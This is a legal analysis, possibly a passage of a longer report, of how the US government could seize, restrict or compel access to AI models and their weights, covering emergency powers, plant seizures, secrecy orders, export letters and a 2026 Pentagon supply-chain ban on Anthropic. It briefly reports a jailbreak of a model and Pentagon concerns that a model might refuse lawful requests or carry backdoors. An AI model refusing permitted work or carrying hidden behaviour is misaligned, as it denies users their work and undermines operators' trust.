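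The government would rely on the definition of wire communication in the FCC's *Communications Act 1934* (1934). The term means sending writing, signals, pictures and sounds by wire or cable, and it includes all "facilities, apparatus, and services" incidental to the transmission. A prompt is writing that reaches the model through a cable, so a lawyer could describe the whole building as a facility for receiving and answering messages.

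That reading goes too far, because the transmission in a data centre is incidental to the computing, not the other way round. If every computer that answers requests over a cable were a communications facility, the President could take over banks, hospitals and online shops under a law about telephones and telegraphs. A court would want clearer words from Congress before accepting that. The routers and cables at the edge of the building fit the term much better. Controlling them under section 706 would let the government cut a model off from its customers, but not obtain the model itself.

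### What declaring an emergency does

Presidents often declare national emergencies. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which is also in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, a declaration only activates powers that Congress has granted in other laws, and the President must name the ones he plans to use. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, President George W. Bush listed nine sections of the laws on the armed forces and the Coast Guard. A declaration would therefore not let a president seize a data centre unless one of the laws he listed allowed it.

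The Act does not define an emergency, so the President has great freedom to declare one. The declaration lapses after a year unless he renews it, and Bush was still renewing his in 2006. Each house is supposed to consider every six months whether to end the emergency. Since 1985, Congress has needed a joint resolution to end one, and because the President can veto it, in practice opponents need two-thirds of both houses.

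An emergency declaration would have a limited legal effect on an AI company. It could make available the radio power in section 706 and the foreign-property powers described below, but not the wire power or the powers over plants in wartime, which depend on a war or the prospect of one. It would make no legal difference to a military order under section 3816 or an order directed at a single company under Title I of the Defense Production Act, which the President can issue without declaring an emergency.

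### Foreign interests under IEEPA

The foreign-property powers come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law Trump cited for his tariffs. It appears in the U.S. Code under *International Emergency Economic Powers*. The emergency must involve an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The President may then block, regulate, prohibit or "direct and compel" dealings in property, including its use and transfer, but only if a foreign country or national has an interest in it.

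The words "direct and compel" appear to help a government that wants a model. "Any interest" is broad, and many AI companies have foreign investors. A government lawyer could argue aggressively that a foreign fund with shares in a company has an interest in its model's weights, and that the President may therefore compel the company to transfer them to the Pentagon.

The company would answer that shareholders own shares, not the company's files. It would also argue that the order had to deal with the foreign threat. A president who feared that the fund would steal the weights could restrict the fund's access to them, but it is hard to see how giving the Pentagon a copy would protect anyone from the fund. After the February 2026 tariff decision, the government also could not expect courts to read IEEPA's verbs broadly.

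IEEPA's confiscation clause supports the same conclusion. When the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked, the clause lets the President take ownership of property, but only if it belongs to foreign persons, organisations or countries that he determines took part in the attack or helped with it. Congress would hardly have included that limit if the President could already use the general power to take an American company's property. He might use the clause to confiscate a hostile state's own model stored on servers it had rented in Virginia, but he could not use it to confiscate Claude.

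IEEPA also has an exemption for information, known as the Berman Amendment. The President may not use the Act to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. The examples in the text include films, photographs, compact disks and news feeds. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) gives this exemption as one reason why IEEPA would have been a shaky basis for the government's June order against Anthropic's models. In a lawsuit filed on 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech argued that the models are informational materials.

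That argument seems stronger for a model's answers, which people read, than for its weights. In either case, the exemption would do little against a seizure, because it stops the President from restricting the import or export of information, and a demand for a copy of the weights inside the United States restricts neither. An AI company fighting such a demand would do better to argue that no foreign interest is involved.

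IEEPA is more useful for demanding information. The President may require anyone to keep records and report under oath on property in which a foreigner has or has had an interest, and to produce contracts, letters and other papers. He could use this power to learn which foreign customers had rented computing power for training models, or what a foreign investor had received from an AI company. It does not allow a general survey of what American models can do.

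### A company that refuses in wartime

Suppose the United States is at war, and the Navy wants to use a company's newest model to find flaws in enemy software. Ships at sea can't count on a connection to the company's servers, so the Navy offers $300 million for its own copy of the weights. The company refuses because it fears that someone will steal the weights or that the Navy will remove the model's safeguards. It offers access through its servers instead.

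The President would probably choose section 4882. The price is far above the $25 million limit in section 3816, so an order under that law would have to wait for 60 days of congressional session. Section 706 doesn't deal with files, and IEEPA requires a foreign interest. The Secretary of Defense therefore orders one copy of the weights under section 4882 at a price he considers reasonable. When the company refuses again, the President has the Army take possession of a data centre that the company owns.

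The company asks a judge for a temporary restraining order. *Youngstown* would help it little, because this time a statute allows the President to seize plants after a company refuses an order. The company would have to argue that the statute does not cover his order, because weights are not "supplies" and a data centre does not manufacture anything.

It might also argue, probably wrongly, that the government may only borrow the plant. The owner of a seized plant receives rent, which implies that the government will return the plant, whereas a copy of the weights on a warship may never come back. But the government would also return a seized shell factory after the war, and not the shells it had made there. The Navy may likewise keep the weights it pays for if they are supplies, so the case depends mostly on whether they are.

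The company might well win on that point in peacetime, but in a real war, with ships at risk, a judge would be more likely to accept the government's reading, or at least to let the Army stay in the building until the court had heard full argument. The judge could limit the damage from a mistake by letting officials run the model on site but forbidding them to take a copy until the court ruled, although that would be little help to ships at sea.

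The government could have avoided much of this argument by asking only for a connection to the company's servers, if that was enough for the Navy. A rated order under the Defense Production Act would have covered that service without anyone having to decide whether a model is a supply.

### Inside the seized building

If the Army won in court, its soldiers could guard a data centre as well as they could a factory, but they might not be able to open the file containing the model. In 1941, taking the building gave the Army most of what it needed. When Roosevelt sent troops to the Air Associates plant in New Jersey, Time reported that 2,100 soldiers arrived with machine guns and fixed bayonets. Controlling the factory gave them control of its machines, and workers who knew how to run them lived nearby.

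A careful company encrypts its stored weights, which makes the file useless without a secret key. It can keep the key in a separate device in another building and require several employees to approve its use. But the chips normally need the weights in readable form while the model is running, so officials who took over a working site might try to copy the weights from memory. They would need skilled engineers and would have to keep the power on, because memory is erased when the machines shut down. Some chips can also encrypt data in memory, which would make copying even harder.

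The company's executives would be the easiest to pressure. An executive who withheld the key to a lawfully ordered file would risk up to three years in prison under Section 4882 for failing to comply. The statute is much less clear about an ordinary engineer who knows how to retrieve the key but has just resigned. It puts the duty to obey on the company and its "responsible head", and has no clause for conscripting staff.

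Cloud hosting is a legal obstacle as well as a practical one, because the weights may be on servers that belong to another company. Under section 3816 the President may seize a facility "of such person", meaning whoever refused the order, and section 4882 likewise requires a refusal by the plant's owner or operator. If the AI company refuses and its cloud provider doesn't, neither section clearly authorizes the Army to enter the provider's building. The government could argue that the AI company operates the part it rents, but that argument would be hard to make if the provider's staff run the machines and many customers share them.

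The government could instead send an order to the cloud provider. Even a willing provider might be unable to hand over a usable model, because it holds an encrypted file and the AI company holds the key. In a war, the 1917 law would let the government take over the facility without waiting for the provider to refuse an order, but the file would still be encrypted. Taking over the building would also interrupt service to every other customer, possibly including the armed forces.

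Officials could also try to use the AI company's contract rights to get into its cloud account. In August 1942 the Army took over the S.A. Woods Machine Company's plant in Boston after the company refused a War Labor Board order on its union contract. Roosevelt authorised the Secretary of War to exercise the company's "existing contractual or other rights". Under a similar order, officials could claim the AI company's rights as a customer and tell the cloud provider to give them access to the account. The modern plant seizure laws authorise the President to take a plant but have no provision on contracts, so the provider would probably want a court order before it agreed. Control of the account would yield the weights only if the decryption key was stored there.

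The plant laws give the President no practical control over copies of the model in other countries. If a copy were in a data centre in Ireland or Japan, he would need the host government's cooperation. This would matter a great deal if the US government wanted to be the only one with the model or to stop the company from offering it to anyone else, but not if it only wanted one working copy. After losing its American site, the company could go on serving customers from abroad unless the US government threatened its executives or used export controls.

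The staff are the hardest part of a company to seize. The wartime takeovers depended on people who were willing to keep working. In another order, Roosevelt told the Secretary of War to let the existing managers carry on "to the maximum degree possible". At S.A. Woods, the Army was enforcing the workers' union contract against their employer, as HUB History's *When the US Army Invaded South Boston* describes, so the workers had a reason to want it there. At the Cleveland Graphite Bronze plant in Ohio, the Army left after two months because it believed that labour and management could work together again, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Cleveland Graphite Bronze Seizure*. At an AI company, the staff might side with management, since some of them would have joined because of the limits the government wanted to remove.

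jhallard expects the damage to begin quietly. Staff would stop working late, write more documents to protect themselves and take twice as long over a model the government had demanded. Three or four senior people would then leave within a month or so, probably starting with the alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so they could join a rival at once. None of this would stop the Navy from running the copy it had, but it would hurt a government that also wanted the next model.

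That protection would weaken as the companies automated their research. jhallard compares a company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one in which 15 executives oversee largely automated work. The second company would be much easier to take over, because prison terms and the threat of replacement work well on executives. The government would still need the keys, but only a few people would have to hand them over.

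## Secrecy orders and government use of inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 (35 U.S.C. §§ 181–188) lets the government forbid an inventor to disclose an invention described in a patent application. Another law, 28 U.S.C. § 1498, lets the government use patented or copyrighted work without permission, and the owner can sue only for money. Either law could affect an AI company, but neither requires it to hand over a model.

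### From patent application to secrecy order

An inventor who wants a patent must tell the public how the invention works, and gets a limited monopoly in return. Keller (2026) writes in *Every Patent Is a Spy Report* that the patent system has rested on this bargain for more than two centuries. The bargain works badly for the government when the invention is a new radar or cipher, so the Act lets the government interrupt the process before the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) publishes anything.

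The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* sets out two procedures, depending on whether the government has a property interest in the invention. If it does, the Commissioner of Patents must order secrecy whenever the head of the interested agency thinks publication "might" harm national security. If it does not, the Commissioner first decides whether publication might be harmful and, if so, shows the application to the defence agencies, which include the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security. If one of them concludes that publication "would" be harmful, the Commissioner must issue the order and withhold the patent.

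In the first stage, 25 of the patent office's nearly 9,000 examiners screen applications as a side duty, spending little more than two minutes on each, according to a union's court motion reported in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). They use a list of sensitive technologies supplied by the defence agencies. The 1971 and 2009 editions both included computers, but the government has not released its current criteria, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which collects the official figures on secrecy orders.

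USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types of secrecy order, which vary in strictness. The mildest lets the inventor use the technical data widely but forbids any disclosure that would be an unlawful export. The second requires the inventor to treat classified data in the application like any other classified material. The third is a general order for cases that fit neither description.

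A secrecy order lasts one year, but the agency that requested it can have it renewed annually, without limit, if it determines that the national interest still requires secrecy. Orders in force during a war last until a year after hostilities end, and those in force during a national emergency last until six months after it ends. Truman's 1950 emergency declaration kept orders in force until 1979. In 2000, the patent office granted a patent on a cipher device whose inventor had applied in 1936.

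### What an inventor can do about an order

While a secrecy order is in force, the application still goes through most of the usual process. According to USPTO's *Examination of Secrecy Order Cases*, examiners with security clearances assess it in a secure location, but they can't grant the patent.

The inventor can petition USPTO to lift the order or permit a particular disclosure, and USPTO passes the petition to a defence agency, which decides. USPTO expects about five petitions a year to lift an order and 20 to change one or allow a disclosure. The application's owner can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The patent attorney Steve Hansen (2026), in *Your patent sucks*, complains that neither route leads to a court.

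The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* sets the penalties for violating a secrecy order. Anyone who knows of an order and wilfully discloses the invention without permission can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to two years, or both. The Commissioner may also treat the invention as abandoned, and the inventor then loses all claims against the government based on it.

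Inventors can't avoid the Act by filing abroad first. Anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a licence to apply for a foreign patent, unless they applied for a US patent at least six months earlier. Inventors who break this rule lose the right to a US patent, except in some cases of honest mistake. A wilful violation carries the same criminal penalties as breaking a secrecy order.

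An inventor can claim compensation under the Act once the office says it would have allowed the patent but for the order. The claim can cover damage caused by the order and any use the government has made of the invention. If the inventor and the agency cannot agree on an amount, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. Hansen thinks such a claim is hard to win because an inventor whose product never reached the market has little evidence of what the product would have earned.

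### The number of orders and their effects

At the end of September 2018, 5,792 secrecy orders were in force. The latest official count, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, is 6,471 at the end of fiscal year 2024. Hansen gave a figure of 6,543 in February 2026.

New orders have risen much faster, from 45 in fiscal 2020 to 125 in 2023 and 356 in 2024. (In its motion, the union put the number at about 50 a year, which fits 2020 but not 2024.) The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of the 356. None of the 356 was a "John Doe" order, the office's term for one imposed on a private inventor with no government backing. There were 43 of those in fiscal 2018 and, by Hansen's count, 18 in fiscal 2025. The recent increase has therefore had little effect on companies that pay for their own research.

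One private couple, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, did challenge their secrecy orders. They had invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles by spraying liquid from the plane. The government imposed the orders in 2009, and the FBI visited their home to warn them not to disclose the technology. After five years of appeals inside the government, they sued the Air Force in May 2014, claiming violations of their free speech and property rights. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, a judge dismissed part of the suit in September 2015 and let the rest proceed, and the government settled for $63,000 that December. It also lifted the orders, so no court decided whether they were constitutional.

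In a 2019 Harvard Business School working paper, the economist Daniel Gross studied the programme during the Second World War, when officials issued thousands of orders, most of which they lifted in 1945. He found that the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view but also held back later inventions that would have built on it. Gaétan de Rassenfosse and colleagues (2023) studied orders under the 1951 Act. Patents that had spent five years under an order, which would be a very long delay in AI, received 45% fewer citations on average and did not catch up after their release. Citations are an imperfect measure of influence, and the agencies do not choose inventions at random, but both studies suggest that secrecy orders work and that much of the burden falls on other inventors.

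### A training method in a patent application

Suppose an AI company applies for a patent on a training method that halves the computing power a model needs. The NSA reads the application and concludes that publication would help China catch up, and the Commissioner issues a general secrecy order.

There is some precedent for this in cryptography, which is also largely mathematics and software. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) counts hundreds of orders on cryptography-related patents over the decades. These orders do not always last. In 1978 the NSA restricted the Phasorphone, a device that disguised telephone calls, but withdrew the order a few months later after the inventors went to the press.

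The company could no longer publish the method or describe it at a conference. BlueIron IP's *Patent Law FAQ* explains that an order also covers related applications containing a significant part of the same material. The standard wording forbids disclosing the invention to anyone who did not already know about it, including the inventor's own employees. This would seriously hinder a company that hires new researchers every week, because it would need a permit before teaching them the method.

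But the company could probably keep using the method and selling access to its models while the order was in force. The Act punishes people for publishing or disclosing an invention, not for using it, and a customer who sends prompts to a model does not learn how the company trained it.

The NSA would also have learned the method from the patent application, which has to describe the invention well enough for other experts to reproduce it. The Act's compensation rules imply that the government may use what it learns. A government laboratory could then use the method to train its own model, but it would not have the company's model.

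### A method that nobody has filed

A company can avoid a secrecy order by keeping its method as a trade secret instead of applying for a patent. The law protects a trade secret as long as the owner takes reasonable care to keep it confidential. The secrecy order process starts with a patent application, so without one the Commissioner has nothing to show the defence agencies or restrict.

A government lawyer could try to stretch the Act by pointing out that an order makes "the invention" secret, not just the application, and that the penalties apply to "whoever" knowingly discloses it. Suppose an AI company and a government laboratory independently discover the same training method, and the laboratory applies for a patent and has the application placed under a secrecy order. If officials then told the company about the order, the Act, read literally, might forbid the company's researchers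 to publish their own discovery.

This argument probably fails. The Act requires the Commissioner to notify the applicant, and has no procedure for people who reach the same result independently. A judge would also hesitate, on free speech grounds, to send people to prison for describing their own work. Even if the argument succeeded, the government would gain very little, because a company that keeps a method as a trade secret was not going to publish it anyway.

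The rule on foreign patents covers even inventions that have never been part of a US application. USPTO expects almost 7,000 requests a year for a licence to file abroad without a US application. But the rule applies only to people who want a patent, so it does not cover a company that relies on trade secrets instead.

The Atomic Energy Act is broader than the Invention Secrecy Act. It makes certain information about nuclear weapons "born secret", meaning secret from the moment somebody writes it down, even if that person has never dealt with the government. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the Atomic Energy Act as the precedent for classifying AI research, and concludes that Congress would have to pass new legislation to do it. This implies that the Invention Secrecy Act does not cover research that nobody has tried to patent.

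Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* considers whether the Atomic Energy Act could apply to an AI system that can work out how to build a nuclear weapon. The Act might cover a weapon design in the system's answers. It seems much less likely to cover a general method for training models, since most uses of such a method have nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

The agencies also have a practical reason to use secrecy orders sparingly against AI companies. If companies expected an order every time they tried to patent a good idea, they would apply for fewer patents, and the government would learn less about their work. It would then have to use a power that lets it demand information, such as section 705 of the Defense Production Act.

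### Secrecy orders and model weights

A patent application for an AI invention normally describes a method or a system and does not include the weights of a trained model. A secrecy order on the application would not automatically make the weights secret, even if the company had used the method to produce them.

The order could still matter if the company planned to publish the weights. The Act forbids disclosing "material information" about an invention under a secrecy order, and a model's files can reveal its architecture. If the invention was a new architecture, publishing the files might disclose it, in which case the company would need permission first. An order on a training method would be less of an obstacle, because the weights may reveal little about how the company produced them.

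The company would not have to give the government a copy of the model in either case. The defence agencies may inspect the application, but the Act does not empower them to demand the underlying product. An agency that wanted the model would have to buy it or find another legal power.

### Using inventions without permission

Normally, a patent owner can ask a court to order an infringer to stop. But if the government uses the invention without a licence, Section 1498 of the U.S. Code, *Patent and copyright cases*, allows the owner only to sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". The same rule protects a contractor who uses the invention for the government with its authorisation or consent.

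The Engelberg Center, a research centre at New York University, recommends the section as a remedy for drug shortages. In the summer of 2020 the COVID-19 treatment remdesivir was so scarce that doctors had to ration it, and patents kept other manufacturers from adding to the supply. The government could have authorised another company to make the drug and paid the patent owner afterwards.

This means that one AI company's patents cannot stop another from building a model for the Pentagon. If Anthropic had patented a training method and refused to license it, the Pentagon could authorise a rival to use the method under a government contract. Anthropic could claim payment but could not block the work. However, the section covers only granted patents. An inventor whose application is under a secrecy order has no patent yet and must claim compensation under the Invention Secrecy Act instead.

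Section 1498 has a similar rule for copyright, which protects a company's code. It is unclear whether copyright also protects model weights, because the law generally requires a human author and an automatic process sets the weights. If it does, claiming copyright might hurt the company, because the government would argue that the company can only sue for money in the Court of Federal Claims, and that no judge can order officials to delete the copy. The company would do better to argue, as the steel companies did in 1952, that the officials had no authority to take its property. That claim is different from copyright infringement, though a court might suspect the company of relabelling an infringement claim.

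### A right to use without the file

The remdesivir example works because a patent describes how to make the drug, so other manufacturers can produce it. There is no equivalent for a frontier model. Even if the government could use every patent Anthropic owned, it would still have to train its own model, which would be different from Anthropic's. That model would probably also be worse if Anthropic had kept its best methods as trade secrets, since section 1498 does not mention trade secrets.

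The right to copy software is likewise useless without access to it. Section 1498 limits what the owner can do after the government has used a work, but it does not require the owner to deliver the work, reveal a password or let officials into a building.

The section matters much more when the government already has the model's weights. Some developers publish their weights under licences that restrict their use. If such a licence banned military use, the Pentagon could still download the model and use it, and if copyright protected the weights, the developer could seek only money through a copyright claim.

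Claude in February 2026 was a harder case. If copies of its weights were already on classified servers, the Pentagon might have tried to run them for purposes its contract with Anthropic prohibited, and argued that section 1498 left Anthropic with only a claim for payment. But Anthropic could also have sued for breach of contract, and section 1498 does not obviously protect a partner such as Palantir from a claim that it broke its own agreement. The Pentagon would have needed technical control of the copies, and Anthropic would have had no duty to update them.

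An owner also cannot count on being paid. In a case reported in Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege*, a software owner accused the government of infringing its patent and copyrights in a program for identifying objects. The government defeated the suit by invoking the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence that would endanger national security. An AI company whose model the military had used on a classified network could face the same defence.

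## Export licences and contract bans used as pressure

A government can put pressure on an AI company without taking anything from it, as the Trump administration did to Anthropic twice in 2026. In March the Pentagon barred the company from defence work as a supply chain risk, and in June the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. Neither measure obliged Anthropic to hand over information or a model, but both made it expensive to refuse officials' earlier requests.

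### Licences for a single company

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main US statute on exports of goods and know-how with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies it through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover physical goods, software and "technology" (information necessary for developing, producing or using an item). Most exports need no licence. An exporter needs one if the item is on the department's control list for the destination country, or if the department is concerned about the recipient or intended use.

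In January 2025 President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the control list. In May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation" (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*). The Commerce Department therefore had no general rule on AI models to apply in June 2026.

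Commerce instead used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a named export. The letter takes effect at once, and the department does not have to publish it or ask for public comments. According to Just Security, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular customers, and has often followed them with public rules.

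A company that wilfully ignores the requirement commits a crime punishable under the Act by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Those penalties are far heavier than those for disobeying an order under the Defense Production Act. If the company applies for a licence, Commerce can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions.

The regulations also apply to transfers within the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, but an engineer on a temporary work visa does.

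### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic received a letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June directing it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

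The government and Anthropic disagree about what led to the letter. In the government's account, given by former White House adviser David Sacks, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) in Fable 5. Sacks described the result as close to a working cyber weapon. According to him, the administration sent the letter only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the flaw or pull the model.

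Anthropic maintained that a tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government knew about these vulnerabilities before the release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them.

If Anthropic is right about GPT-5.5, restricting Fable 5 alone did little to stop an attacker, who could have switched to the rival model. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Hegseth celebrated the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, which weakened the argument that the decision was purely technical. Still, a jailbreak that yields only minor flaws today may yield serious ones once more people try it, and Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

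In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic loosen the restrictions on Claude, and in June officials demanded that it strengthen those on Fable 5. An export licence suits the second demand better, because the Commerce Department can plausibly say that a model with weak safeguards should not reach foreigners until the company fixes them.

Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, according to Conner's analysis for Lawfare, so the withdrawal lasted 19 days.

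### Does answering a prompt export the model?

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review, Commerce was targeting two kinds of transaction: "sending or taking" the model out of the United States and releasing it to a foreign national.

Anthropic would be sending a model abroad if it copied the model's weights to a server in Ireland, and releasing it to a foreign national if it let a Canadian engineer in San Francisco open the file. Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export control because they are the technology itself.

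Even here, a company could argue that the rule on deemed exports does not cover weights. The rule covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but excludes object code, the unreadable version that a computer runs. Weights are also unreadable and run by a computer. The government would answer that Biden's rule classed weights as technology, not software, and that people can benefit from having a model's weights without reading them. The government's answer is probably better, though it would rely on a rule that the government itself had scrapped.

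A control on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including researchers the company needed to repair the flaw. Ordinary customers would not have been affected, because they never receive the weights.

To stop customers from using the models, Commerce had to treat access as an export. When a user abroad types a prompt, the model runs on Anthropic's servers and returns text, but the user does not see its weights, source code or design. Commerce explained in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. The department has also long treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Harvard Law Review concludes that calling an answered prompt a release of the model would be "a considerable stretch".

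Commerce could reply by pointing to distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has repeatedly warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way. If enough answers amount to a rough copy of the model, selling answers to foreigners gradually transfers the model to them.

Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to argue that giving a foreigner a model's answers amounts to releasing the model, because the answers can be used to distil it. It responds by comparing answers to object code. Giving a foreigner object code in the United States is not a deemed export of the source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from one to the other, slowly and imperfectly. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make sharing answers count as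 releasing the model.

Distillation takes a massive number of queries, so the risk of it might justify limits on heavy users or suspicious accounts, but hardly a ban that covers a French student asking for help with an essay. And the government's public complaint in June was about a jailbreak, not copying.

Rozenshtein raises another theory that fits the jailbreak better. The regulations define technology as necessary information, so an answer explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool might itself be technology, and sending it to a foreigner would be an export. This theory avoids the question of release, because the user clearly receives the answer. But Commerce would then have to justify banning millions of harmless answers to prevent a few dangerous ones. To do that, it would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate them, which is what the two sides dispute.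 The letter also named the two models rather than a category of answer.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network. The vote is some evidence that existing law does not cover remote use, since the House would have had less reason to pass the bill if Commerce already had that power. One chamber's vote does not settle what an older statute means, but if the bill became law, a future letter like the one in June would be much harder to challenge.

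### The provisions Commerce cited

The letter cited 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a regulation on exports for military intelligence that applies to users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Commerce applied it to all foreign nationals, so it also covered users such as a Japanese hospital or a Canadian schoolteacher. The letter did not explain how Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would serve military intelligence.

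Commerce also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The provision lists informing a person that they need a licence as an example of such a control. It suits the letter better because it is not limited to particular countries. However, the controls are supposed to apply to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, and Commerce would have to show that it had done this for the two models. The government would also still have to prove that access is an export, because the section authorises controls on exports.

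If a challenge based on the list of countries had succeeded, a judge might have struck down the order for everyone except users from China, Russia, Venezuela and the other listed countries. Anthropic might still have had to keep the models offline for everyone, because it could not verify its users' nationality. Until AI companies can do this, even a narrow and lawful order could work as a global ban.

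Section 734.7 exempts published software from the regulations, so a developer that had already released its weights to the public would have a strong defence. Harvard Law Review says Anthropic also had a plausible claim to the exemption, though a model that customers could use but never download seems a poor example of published software. The exemption gives companies an odd incentive to publish a model's weights, which makes the model harder for the government to restrict but also much harder for anyone to keep from foreign spies.

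### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer and AI company that makes litigation software, sued the US government over the order in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and called the model integral to its platform. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to request an injunction.

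Legion's choice of arguments would have been limited, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the usual rules on judicial review of agencies. A challenger can't just argue that an order was arbitrary or badly explained, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon. It has to show that the department went beyond the statute altogether or violated the Constitution. The dispute over the word "release" falls under the first ground, because if access is not an export, the Act gives Commerce no power over it.

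Legion sued 11 days after the letter took effect, and the letter ceased to apply eight days later. Legion dropped its suit after Anthropic's models became available again, according to its lawyers at Spencer Fane in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge decided the matter.

Commerce can therefore impose a damaging restriction on a weak legal basis and lift it before a court rules, which leaves the next company to receive a letter with no precedent to cite. Courts can sometimes hear a case after a restriction has ended if the same thing is likely to happen again too quickly for review. But a company that has just got its product back, and needs the same officials' goodwill for its next one, may prefer to drop the lawsuit.

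### Two laws for excluding a supplier

The Pentagon's contract ban has been examined much more fully. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before Hegseth's ultimatum expired at 5 p.m., President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour after the post, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

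The following week, on 4 March, Anthropic received the formal decisions in two letters from the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Each letter relied on a different statute. Both statutes let the department keep a supplier out of its systems because of a supply chain risk, but they define that risk differently, and legal challenges go to different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
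|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What it protects | National security systems | Covered information technology products and the data on them |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Other steps | Consult procurement officials, obtain an intelligence risk assessment, notify Congress | Give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, which can wait if the need is urgent |
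| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit court of appeals only |
| Position in November 2026 | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September, with a request for rehearing pending |

Congress wrote section 3252 after a Senate committee warned in a 2010 report that a globalised technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The section covers the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Section 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, repeats much of section 3252's language but adds extracting data and replaces "subvert" with "manipulate".

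Both laws give the government only the right not to buy. Hegseth nonetheless announced that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Anthropic's lawyers pointed out that this was contradictory, since it is hard to see why the military should keep using Claude until September if it was so dangerous that contractors had to stop using it on one day's notice.

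### The Pentagon's reasons

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned that the model might "drift" as Anthropic added new data, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a black box that could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

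Michael also relied on the company's conduct, saying Anthropic had insisted on limits stricter than the law and had asked for an approval role in operations. He later said the approval role referred to a meeting on 4 December 2025, at which Anthropic told the Pentagon to call for permission, in real time, if it needed an exception to one of the limits. He also said that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press during private negotiations, and that during an active operation one of its executives had questioned how the military was using Claude.

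His concern is reasonable even without a secret backdoor. Officers planning a mission need to know whether their tools will work, and Anthropic openly trains Claude to follow principles it chose. If the model refuses a lawful request at a bad moment, the result may be the same whether the refusal comes from sabotage or well-intentioned design. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the Pentagon cannot accept a vital supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses.

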